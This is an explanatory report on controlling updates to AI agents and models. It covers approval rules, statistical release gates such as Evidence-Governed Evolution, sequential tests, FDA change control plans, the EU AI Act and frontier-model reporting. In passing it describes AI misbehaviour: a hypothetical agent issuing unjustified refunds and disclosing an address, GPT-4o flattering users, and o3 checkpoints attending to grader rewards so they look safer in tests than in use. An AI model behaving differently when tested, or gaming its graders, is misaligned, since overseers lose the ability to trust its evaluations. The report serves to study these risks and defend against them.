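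Compensation is often incomplete. Some customers will have closed their accounts, and a bank may reject a reversal. Staff also have to separate the 900 bad refunds from the justified ones. Taking money back from customers who did nothing wrong would also anger many of them, so the shop might reasonably recover only the largest amounts and accept the rest as a loss.

The shop cannot undo the disclosure, because the stranger already knows the address. It can limit further harm by warning the customer, and if the agent had revealed a password, the shop could change it.

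### Approval before the action

If an action could cause harm that nobody can fully repair, the control has to come before the action. Waghmare and Sufi divide actions into five classes and suggest a default rule for each. The examples here are from the parcel shop.

| Class | Example | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up a parcel | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private note after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone |
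| Compensable | Paying a refund | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing someone's access to an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending a customer's address to an outsider | Never act without approval |

A budget would have helped the shop even if nobody had noticed a problem with the new version. Suppose justified refunds normally come to €2,000 a day and the agent may pay out up to €2,500 a day without approval. The unjustified refunds added almost €3,900 a day, so the agent would have reached its limit on the first Monday. Staff would then have seen an unusual queue of requests a week earlier.

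Agents can ask for approval too often. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules, without any budget for compensable actions, to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs and counted 1,904 requests for approval. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. People who receive this many requests may start approving them without reading them.

Classifying the actions is also difficult. Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels mark 115 of 536 existing tools as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI system, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. The shop would have to classify its own tools and test whether each undo works.

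If an agent can rewrite its prompt, memory and code, the rule for approving those changes has to be in software the agent can't change. Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every self-modification, safety tests before each one takes effect, and human review of any attempt to change the agent's goals or safety limits.

The person approving a refund should also see the tracking record and the customer's message, because the agent's reasons may come from the same bad memory. When the agent refunded a customer who had only asked about exchanges, it defended the decision by citing the 99.5% success rate.

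## Evidence-Governed Evolution: a statistical test for accepting updates

The release gates described so far mostly accept a new version if it scores high enough or, in Pioneer's case, breaks no more than two cases that used to work. These rules don't limit how often a harmful update passes by chance.

In November 2026, Subodh Lonkar, an independent researcher, proposed Evidence-Governed Evolution (EGE) in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. EGE is a gate that does set a limit, and the limit covers a whole series of updates. It is meant for agents that change themselves, but it would work the same way for updates that people write.

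### From candidate to release

Suppose the parcel shop's agent proposes a new prompt that should better handle parcels the new courier loses. Under EGE, the shop would take six steps.

1. Freeze the candidate, so that neither the agent nor the staff can alter it during the test.
2. Run it on fresh tasks that nobody has used to build or tune it, and run the older version on the same tasks for comparison.
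3. Require a meaningful gain on at least one goal chosen in advance. For example, the candidate might have to resolve at least 3 percentage points more lost-parcel cases than the current version.
4. Require non-inferiority on every protected measure, such as checking a customer's identity before giving out an address. A non-inferiority test shows that a new version is not worse than a reference by more than a stated margin.
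5. Apply fixed rules that no score can outweigh. For example, the candidate may not raise its own refund limit.
6. Run a canary with limited traffic and permissions, and with stop conditions set beforehand.

If the candidate fails at any step, or the evidence is inconclusive, the shop keeps the old version.

The tasks have to be fresh because scores on a small test set quickly become inflated when the set is reused. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored higher on a fixed test set. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on separate tasks. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to favor versions that did well partly by luck. If the shop uses a test result to repair a candidate, it needs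 new tasks to test the repaired version.

The fourth step uses a non-inferiority test, which accepts an update only if there is enough evidence that any loss in performance is within a tolerated limit. A weaker rule would release an update unless a test detected harm, so updates would pass most easily when the test was small and noisy. Suppose an update lowers a score by 20 points, the company tolerates a loss of 5, and the measurement has a standard error of 10 points. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) calculates that the weaker rule would release this update 56% of the time, and a non-inferiority test less than 0.1% of the time.

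The difference can grow when a company checks many groups of tasks. In one of the paper's simulations, a model slightly exceeded the tolerated loss on one of 32 groups. The weaker rule, adjusted to avoid false alarms across all the groups, released the model in 99.7% of trials, while the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. Some companies already use non-inferiority tests on guardrail metrics in A/B tests. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) combines this kind of test with a test for improvement on the metrics an update is meant to raise.

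The fixed rules cover harms that a company would not accept for any gain. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, gives an invented example of an agent that approves product reviews. A prompt edit raises its overall pass rate from 91.0% to 93.5%, but the agent now approves 3 of 20 test reviews that contain personal data. Song would block the edit whatever its total score. Even zero failures in 20 cases would be weak evidence, since the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. Lonkar therefore prefers checks that ordinary software can enforce, such as a list of permitted tools, and advises against relying only on a trained classifier.

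### The lower confidence bound

For each task, an automated judge scores both versions between 0 and 1, and the shop records the difference. The average difference over $n$ tasks, $\bar{d}$, may be too high by chance, and the judge may also be biased towards the new version, perhaps because its replies are longer.

To measure the judge's bias, the shop takes another $m$ fresh tasks and has both the judge and a more trustworthy procedure, such as trained staff, score the two versions. On average, the judge's difference exceeds the trusted difference by $\bar{w}$. The lower confidence bound on the true change is then

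$$L = \left(\bar{d} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}}\right) - \left(\bar{w} + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/c)}{m}}\right).$$

Here $e$ is the accepted probability that the first sample is misleading by chance, and $c$ is the same probability for the second sample. Both square roots come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to be from its true value. The second square root is larger because the judge's error on a task can range from −2 to 2, while the difference between two scores ranges only from −1 to 1. The update passes on the goal if $L$ is at least the required gain, and on a protected measure if $L$ is at least the negative of the tolerated loss.

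Testing many candidates gives a harmful one many chances to pass by luck. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a search through 100 harmful candidates with no correction for their number released one in 97.5% of trials, while a corrected test did so in 3.0%. EGE gives all candidates a shared error budget $\alpha$, and for candidate number $j$ with $R$ tests it sets

$$e = c = \frac{3\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2 R}.$$

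With a budget of 5%, the first candidate uses about 3.04 percentage points, the second 0.76 and the tenth 0.03. Because $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6}$, the total never exceeds 5%, however many candidates follow. The count $j$ must never restart, even after a rollback, or the total could exceed 5%. *SGM* (2025), an earlier proposal for self-modifying systems, has the same condition.

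Take one goal, one protected measure and 5,000 tasks in each sample. The margins are then as follows.

| Candidate | $e$ and $c$ | Evaluation margin | Judge-correction margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0076 | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.133 |
| Tenth | 0.000076 | 0.062 | 0.123 | 0.185 |

Suppose the judge's scores show the new prompt raising the share of lost-parcel cases resolved by 20 points, of which an estimated 3 are bias, based on the second sample. The best estimate of the gain is then 17 points. If this is the first candidate, $L$ is 3.7 points, so the prompt passes the shop's 3-point requirement. With the same evidence, a tenth candidate would fail because $L$ would be −1.5 points.

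The protected measure is harder to test. If the new prompt has no effect on identity checks, and both samples reflect this exactly, $L$ is −13.3 points. With a tolerated loss of 2 points, the shop would have to reject a safe update. It would need about 220,000 tasks in each sample to reduce the total margin to 2 points. If the agent's log shows whether the identity check took place, the shop needs no judge and no correction, and about 24,000 tasks would be enough.

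The test needs this many tasks largely because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the greatest variation the scores could have. Two versions of an agent usually give equally good answers to most tasks, so the differences between their scores vary much less. If they differed on only 5% of tasks, a less cautious, approximate test would need about 740 tasks to reach the same 2-point margin. Lonkar mentions tighter formulas but doesn't use them.

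A more basic problem is that estimating the judge's bias requires trusted scores for both versions on 5,000 tasks. The shop could test the update directly on those scores, with a margin of 0.044. Under EGE's formulas, including the judge only adds uncertainty, which widens the margin to 0.133.

An LLM judge becomes useful when the estimate is corrected for how often the judge agrees with the trusted scores. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), if the judge is accurate enough, the corrected estimate can vary less than one based on human scores alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that when the judge's bias was substantial, uncorrected 90% confidence intervals never contained the true value.

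### Small losses that add up

EGE tests whether a candidate improves on the current version, but it compares the candidate's protected measures with those of a fixed older version. If it compared them with the current version instead, losses small enough to pass each test could add up over successive updates, as they could with Composer's frequent updates.

In drug trials, statisticians call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, the approved drugs can slowly get worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Each proposed model was 2.5 points worse at either detecting disease or clearing healthy patients, and 1.25 points better at the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so every two updates lowered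 both by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each model only with the last approved one let both measures decline significantly.

Comparing with the original version prevents this, but an agent that has improved can then lose all of the improvement and still pass. In a second simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed models first improved and then alternately declined and improved. Comparing only with the original version worked worst among the policies that tested updates.

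A company will therefore want to replace the reference from time to time. EGE requires a separate test for this, in which the new reference $A_{k+1}$ may be worse than the old one $A_k$ by at most $\rho_k$ on each protected measure. Let $Q(A)$ be the true score of version $A$. After $K$ changes of reference, the current version's total change since the start is

$$Q(A) - Q(A_0) = \left[Q(A) - Q(A_K)\right] + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[Q(A_{k+1}) - Q(A_k)\right].$$

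The intermediate scores cancel, which is why the two sides are equal. The test of the current version keeps the first bracket at or above $-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is its tolerated loss, and each change of reference keeps its own bracket at or above $-\rho_k$. Therefore

$$Q(A) - Q(A_0) \ge -\left(\epsilon + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\rho_k\right).$$

Ten changes of reference at 1 point each plus a final margin of 2 points permit a total loss of 12 points. With a single fixed reference, the limit would stay at 2 points through any number of updates. To limit the total loss over the ten changes to 5 points, the shop would have to cut the tolerance at each change to 0.3 points. Sample sizes grow with the inverse square of the margin, so each of those tests would need about 11 times as many tasks.

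*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) tested the choice of reference with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which repeatedly rewrote a prompt that it used for six kinds of maths problem. In 13 of 30 runs where the acceptance rule used only the average score, the score on at least one kind of problem fell more than 20 points below its starting level at some stage, although the average had risen. In one run, the first accepted edit raised the average from 39% to 61% but lowered the score on simple geometry from 29% to 8%. When the rule compared the score on each kind of problem with its starting level, or with the best level it had reached, no such loss occurred in 30 runs.

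By the end of each run, later edits had repaired all the large losses. A company that checked only the latest version would have found nothing wrong, although users had already received the faulty versions.

Comparing performance on each kind of problem with the previous version's also prevented large losses in this experiment, but each run had only about four accepted edits, too few for small losses to add up. In longer simulated runs where improving one task often harmed another, that rule lost a category in 20% to 58% of runs, depending on the problem. With a fixed reference or a best-level reference, the figure was under 1%. The protection moderately reduced the gain in average score. In the language-model experiment, the average rose by 37 points with the fixed reference and by 44 with a rule that accepted any edit that raised the average.

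### The simulation, and what it left out

Lonkar tested EGE only in a computer simulation, not on a real agent. The simulation had 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates each, and each candidate had an even chance of being good or harmful. Good candidates raised the goal score by 25 points and harmful ones lowered it by 10. The required gain was 5 points.

When the judge overrated every candidate by 25 points, harmful updates looked like 15-point gains. A rule without the judge correction accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns would contain no harmful candidate by chance, so this rule probably accepted a harmful update in every campaign that had one. The corrected rule accepted none in any campaign. When the judge's bias was 10 points or zero, neither rule accepted a harmful update.

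The corrected rule needed large samples to accept good updates reliably. With 5,000 tasks per sample, it accepted 52.6% of good updates when the judge was unbiased, 76.2% when the bias was 0.10 and 65.7% when it was 0.25. These figures may contain an error, because the method subtracts the bias, so the acceptance rate should hardly depend on it, and the stated design implies a rate of roughly two-thirds in all three conditions. With 20,000 tasks, the rule accepted every good update.

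This was an easy test. Good and harmful updates were 35 points apart, while real updates usually differ by much less. The protected score never changed, and the tolerated loss was 20 points, so the simulation did not test whether EGE catches an update that improves performance on the goal but damages something else. Such updates have caused the most trouble in practice.

In another run, the judge again overrated the new versions by 0.25, but by only 0.05 on the second sample, which is used to measure its bias. EGE then accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns, even with 100,000 tasks per sample. This could happen at the shop if staff scored only short, simple conversations and the judge overrated long ones the most.

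### Harms too rare for an average

Suppose again that the agent gives a customer's address to a stranger once in 10,000 conversations. A protected measure with a 2-point margin would not detect even a hundredfold increase in disclosures, which would lower the average by only about 1 point. With a margin of 0.01 points, EGE's formula would require almost a billion tasks. Lonkar acknowledges that averages represent rare catastrophes poorly and suggests separate limits on how often such catastrophes occur.

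The simplest such limit is a long run without a failure. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000.$$

If the testers see one failure, they need about 47,000 runs to rule out the same rate.

It is harder still to show that an update has made a rare harm more common. In an A/B test with equal groups, the number of tasks needed per group is approximately

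$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new rates. The constants correspond to a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. For a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the result is about 185,000 tasks per group. With 10,000 conversations a day split evenly, the shop would need 37 days. By then, the new version would have disclosed about 37 addresses, compared with about 18 for the old one.

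Large companies can collect this much data, but they also have more users to harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can behave safely throughout a small trial and still give dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour, then track how the highest of these probabilities rises as they add requests. From that trend, they could forecast risks at up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

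*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a different shortcut, importance sampling. Testers draw answers from a deliberately less safe model, which produces harmful ones more often, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the real model is to give it. This took 5% of the samples that ordinary testing would need. The method estimates the risk for a given request, however, so testers still have to find the requests that matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies the same idea to harms that might occur once in a billion runs.

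When ordinary software can block a harm, blocking it is usually better than measuring it. The shop could have a program compare the address in each outgoing reply with the identity check in the log. It would then need to test the program, but that is much easier than testing the language model for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

### Checking a test while it runs

Staff running a canary or an A/B test naturally want to look at the results every day. If they use an ordinary statistical test and stop as soon as the result is significant, they will get too many false alarms. A 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when they look once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. With five equally spaced looks, the false-alarm rate is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%.

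*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey in which the true effect was zero and checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests gave far too many false positives. A sequential test, which is designed for repeated checking, kept the false positive rate below 5%.

If staff stop a test whenever the new version looks worse, they will withdraw good updates, and if they stop whenever it looks better, they will release useless or harmful ones.

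One kind of sequential test works like a series of bets. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses it to decide whether an agent should keep a change to its prompt. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the test counts only tasks on which exactly one succeeds. Each of these tasks is treated as a bet on the new version, using half of an imaginary sum of money that starts at 1. The sum is multiplied by 1.5 if the new version wins and by 0.5 if it loses.

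If the new version is no better than the old one, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that a starting stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 1 in 20. Staff can therefore check the total after every task and accept the update when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting that candidate. Eight wins in a row would be enough. To watch for harm, they can bet on the old version instead.

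If each bet stakes half the money, the total tends to shrink unless the new version wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the two versions differ. An update that wins 60% of those tasks is a real improvement but will probably fail the test, however long it runs. Smaller bets can detect smaller improvements but take longer to confirm large ones.

Software companies already use sequential tests for canary releases. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a system at Netflix that monitors a release continuously and can stop it automatically while controlling false alarms. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test within a single task, so an agent can stop partway when its steps suggest it will fail.

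EGE doesn't include its own sequential test. Its formulas assume that the shop fixes the sample sizes beforehand and checks the results only once. For the canary, Lonkar requires either a sequential method or simple fixed limits, such as stopping after the third wrongly disclosed address.

### Whether the evidence is worth its cost

EGE can require a very large amount of testing and staff time. Lonkar calculates that, with three measures and a 5% budget, the first candidate needs 84,564 tasks per measure to have a high chance of being accepted if it clears the required level by 10 points. The tenth needs 158,247 and the hundredth 231,929. Most of these tasks need trusted scores. For the first candidate, staff would have to score 67,651 pairs of answers per measure. At one minute per answer, that is more than 2,200 hours of work per measure, or over a year for one person.

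Cursor's Composer loop produces a new checkpoint every five hours, so it would reach its hundredth candidate in three weeks. EGE would therefore be practical only for occasional releases, not for every checkpoint. The shop would need somewhat less data if it didn't divide the budget among the protected measures. Zhang and colleagues show that dividing it is unnecessary when a candidate must pass every test, because a harmful update is accepted only if it passes the test for the measure it harms.

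Even a less demanding version of the test would reject many good updates. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a public set of handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time because there was too little data to prove the new one safe. Keeping the old version is sensible if it is safe, but when OpenAI found that GPT-4o was flattering users, waiting for 84,564 test results before changing the prompt would have prolonged the harm. A company therefore needs a faster route for urgent repairs, and should run the full test afterwards.

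The evidence that stricter rules produce better agents is mixed. ZayxShawn found that when no real improvement was available, agents that kept every apparent gain made 13 to 21 useless changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in early experiments but not in a larger, preregistered study. In that study, the stricter rules they tried, including ZayxShawn's, did not give better final results than keeping whichever version scored higher.

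Both studies measured average accuracy, but the case for EGE depends more on protecting particular behaviours. Hamm and Zhang's experiment supports that case more directly, although it used maths problems and one small model. For an agent that makes payments or handles private data, separate limits on important behaviours and a fixed reference seem worth having, even without EGE's full sample sizes.

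### Harms outside the measurements

The guarantee covers only what the company measures, so without a test for flattery, EGE could have approved OpenAI's GPT-4o update too. Adding measures increases the evaluation margin slowly, because $R$ appears only inside a logarithm. With 100 measures instead of two, the margin for the first candidate rises from 0.044 to 0.059. But a safe update then has to pass 100 tests, so there is a greater chance that at least one will be inconclusive.

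Some losses don't affect any score. Hamm and Zhang note that an update can remove one of several safeguards against the same failure. If both the prompt and a separate program stop the agent from disclosing addresses, deleting the line in the prompt doesn't change the test score. The harm appears later, when somebody changes the program. A reviewer who reads the edit could notice the deletion, so statistical tests should not replace ordinary review.

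Conditions of use also change, and the bound applies only to tasks like those in the sample. It may fail when the courier changes its tracking pages or customers start sending photos. The limit on total loss is restricted in the same way, because the scores in its derivation cancel only if every test uses the same measure and the same mix of tasks. The shop would have to draw new tasks regularly and run the reference version on them too.

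For that, the shop needs a reference model it can still run. Most teams use models from a supplier, which may retire the old one. Saved answers from the old model would help only with old tasks. The shop should therefore test a replacement reference while the old model is still available, and count the loss that test permits towards its total.

The hardest problem is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. More test data measures its behaviour under test more precisely, but not its behaviour in use. Comparing two versions removes this error if being tested changes their behaviour equally, but an update may increase the difference between behaviour in tests and in use. In the experiments on OpenAI's o3, later checkpoints paid more attention to what the grader was supposed to reward, so a newer version could look safer in tests while becoming less safe in use.

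Fresh tasks help somewhat if they come from real conversations and look like ordinary work. The shop could also use the same log to compare how often the agent skips an identity check in the tests and in the canary. If it does so in 1% of test conversations and 4% of live ones with similar customers, the tests don't reliably predict live behaviour. This comparison works only for behaviour frequent enough to count, so a model that misbehaves rarely, and only outside tests, could pass both.

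## Medical devices: updates approved in advance by regulators

Under EGE, the company that wants to release an update also decides how much loss to tolerate, without outside approval. In the United States, medical device makers can agree on such limits with a regulator beforehand. A maker writes a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan together with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release the planned updates without seeking authorisation again.

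Without a plan, a maker generally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That works for a metal implant, but the maker of software that learns from new patients may want to improve it several times a year. The FDA proposed the plans in 2019, and the first appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One early plan covered Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff who aren't ultrasound specialists take images of the heart.

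Congress gave the plans a firm legal basis in December 2022. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, a change that follows an approved plan needs no new application. The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker can't get a faulty product approved by promising to fix it later.

The number of devices that might use such plans is growing. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) counted more than 1,250 authorised AI-enabled devices in the FDA's database in July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024, though this total includes devices without a plan. Other countries may adopt such plans too. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has agreed on principles for them.

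### The three parts of a plan

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Like the December 2024 edition, it recommends a plan in three parts. The guidance isn't binding, so a maker may propose another way to meet the law.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. It also states how often updates will come, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on more data of the same kind or making the software work with a new brand of scanner. A plan can't change what the device is for. The FDA also expects to reject most changes to the conditions or patients the device covers, because their safety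 would be hard to judge in advance.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will build, test and release each change.

| Topic | What the maker should explain |
|---|---|
| Data | Where new cases will come from, who decides the correct answers, and how test cases stay hidden from developers |
| Retraining | What starts a round of retraining, such as a set amount of new data, and which parts of the model may change |
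| Testing | The measures, pass marks, sample sizes and statistical tests, all chosen beforehand |
| Release and monitoring | How the update reaches users, what they learn about it, and how the maker will track harm |

The FDA's data requirements are stricter than those of most companies discussed so far. Test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases. If the maker plans to reuse a test set, the FDA asks how it will stop developers from learning too much about the set, the problem that inflated scores in Hu and Tang's experiments. The maker also has to justify its source of correct answers, which would be difficult for a company that trained on thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

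In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how one change affects another, and describes their combined effect. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had each looked good separately, and an assessment like this would at least have prompted OpenAI to consider how they might combine. But the maker writes the assessment before the updates exist and can only predict their combined effect. The protocol therefore has to include tests of the whole device, with the changes made one at a time and together.

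### A worked example in intensive care

The FDA illustrates its guidance with a hypothetical patient monitor. The software reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. It gives too many false alarms, so the maker plans to retrain it on more data. Under the plan, the new version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) may be lower than the original's by no more than a fixed margin. The sensitivity requirement is a non-inferiority test like the one in EGE.

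The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original version detects 90% of unstable patients and the plan allows a loss of 3 percentage points. If the new version is exactly as sensitive, the maker needs about 620 recorded cases of instability to have an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence, taking the original's 90% as known. A hospital network could collect that many, and the test would cover missed emergencies, the most important harm.

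In the FDA's first scenario, the new version passes. The maker releases it, updates the instructions, tells users and records the change, all without filing a new application.

In the second, the retrained model is as accurate as before, but it can now also predict instability before it starts. The maker wants to advertise this, and the FDA would require a new application because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Doctors might treat a patient because of a prediction, so a false prediction could cause a different kind of harm from a false alarm.

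If an update fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and must not release the update. The maker may rerun the test only if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan itself. Rerunning is reasonable if, for example, a damaged file spoiled the results, but each repeat gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck.

### Who checks the updates

The FDA reviews the plan but doesn't check each update before release. The maker tests each update, so the system depends on the maker's honesty and competence. For the riskiest class of devices, the FDA must refuse a plan if the maker's manufacturing and quality controls don't meet the rules. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal product, which the FDA can seize. A software company that ignores its own release gate faces no similar penalty.

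The FDA also recommends that makers publish a summary of the planned changes, the tests and the results an update must achieve. A hospital can then ask whether the latest update achieved those results.

After release, the maker should be able to link harmful events to particular versions and notice if performance has fallen for one group of patients. Rollback gets much less attention. It appears in one question in an appendix, where the FDA asks whether the maker will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable".

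A maker can better repair harm if it runs old patient data through the new model and tells users when a result has changed in a way that matters. If a faulty update had missed tumours for two months, restoring the old version would protect only future patients, but running the stored scans again could identify the people who need to come back.

These controls cover the software better than the people who use it. In 2020, Sara Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should assess the whole system around medical AI, including how doctors respond to it. For example, an update that cuts false alarms could lead nurses to trust the monitor more and check patients less often, which a test on recorded signals would not show.

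### Small losses under a plan

Under the FDA's guidance, the maker should compare each new version with both the last version and the original device. This guards against the slow decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

The law also protects against a similar problem between companies, where each could start from a slightly worse device than the one before. A maker often gets a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called a predicate. A competitor may compare its device only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with later versions released under the plan.

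Both protections have a limit. When a maker applies to make a change outside its plan, the application covers the current device, including earlier updates. The FDA wants to know how that device performs but doesn't intend to review again whether those updates were adequate. Once cleared, the changed device can serve as a predicate. If the maker measures losses from this version in its next plan, the monitor could lose another 3 points, and the permitted losses would add up as they did when EGE changed its reference. The maker could prevent this by keeping the first version as a permanent comparison.

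### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes hiring software and many medical devices. A provider must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and must do so again after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

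Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes, which has much the same effect for updates that staff make by hand.

The main difference from the American system is who has to approve the planned changes. An independent body assesses most high-risk medical devices, but the providers of hiring software and many other high-risk systems do the assessment alone. Such a provider could therefore write and approve its own list of permitted changes, then rely on it later to avoid a new assessment. The documentation still has to show how the system will continue to comply, but an authority might examine it only after something has gone wrong.

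The Act also requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. These data could reveal a slow decline, but the definition of substantial modification refers to a single change and includes no rule for assessing the combined effect of several. A provider might judge 20 updates separately and find that none affects compliance, even though the final system would fail the original assessment. Comparing each version with the one first assessed would avoid this problem.

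Under the Act's original timetable, these rules applied to hiring software and similar systems from August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028. On either timetable, the high-risk rules did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The parcel shop's agent probably isn't high-risk, so the shop could change its refund rules without a new assessment under this part of the Act.

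### When a general-purpose model needs a new assessment

Separate rules cover the large models that many agents run on. The EU's obligations for these models have applied since August 2025, and companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

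OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company intends to follow both. For models that EU law covers, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined". It gives three examples:

- Further training has materially changed what the model can do.
- New uses or connections to OpenAI's other systems have materially increased the risk.
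- A serious incident has occurred.

OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. It won't do so if their abilities haven't materially changed since the last report update, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. Between full assessments it may run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model, but the wording doesn't require it to.

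Under the Code, if a company's deliberate change to a model triggers a new report, the company must finish the assessment before releasing the change. The word "materially" matters because a company can release a change below that threshold before assessing it.

Whether a series of small updates counts as a material change depends on which version the company compares them with. Suppose OpenAI treated a rise of 5 points on a test of dangerous skills as material, and each monthly update added 2. No update would qualify if compared with the previous month's version, but the third would if compared with the version in the last report, because the total rise would be 6 points. OpenAI's wording for the six-month check suggests a comparison with the last reported version, which is safer. But the framework gives no figure for a material change, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI should have acted.

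California's SB 53 leaves a similar gap. It requires large developers to explain how they decide that a model is substantially modified, but OpenAI's framework describes triggers for models under EU law and gives no separate test for California. Small updates do add up under SB 53 in one respect, because the law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including all later fine-tuning.

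However, the amount of computing an update uses is a poor guide to its safety. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the parcel shop fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, one pass through its 4,000 conversations, which contain 4 million tokens, uses less than a millionth of that threshold. Yet Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could remove most of a model's refusals.

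These rules are also designed for disasters. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The main categories are cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over the model. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter users harms people one at a time and adds no dangerous skill, so it would probably not trigger a new report. Nor, probably, would an update that led an agent to disclose customers' addresses.

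### From a narrow device to an open-ended agent

The patient monitor is well suited to a pre-approved update plan because it receives a few known signals and has one main output, an alarm. Its maker can list the ways it can fail and count them. A chatbot that advises patients can receive any question, and its answers may become more like instructions as the conversation goes on.

The FDA began to address this in August 2026 with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper proposes no change in policy and doesn't settle whether the FDA already has the legal powers it would need. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments and that their advice differed widely.

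According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how badly a mistake could hurt someone. It is considering tests of knowledge, communication and safe behaviour, modelled on the way doctors qualify. An agent would also have to show that it can safely plan and carry out a multi-step task. The maker would then confirm the results with real cases, possibly in shadow mode.

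Options for regulating updates range from a note in the company's own records to FDA permission before each release, with change control plans as one option in between. Repeating the original tests after an update would catch a general decline in ability, but might miss a change in behaviour that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's evaluations missed flattery.

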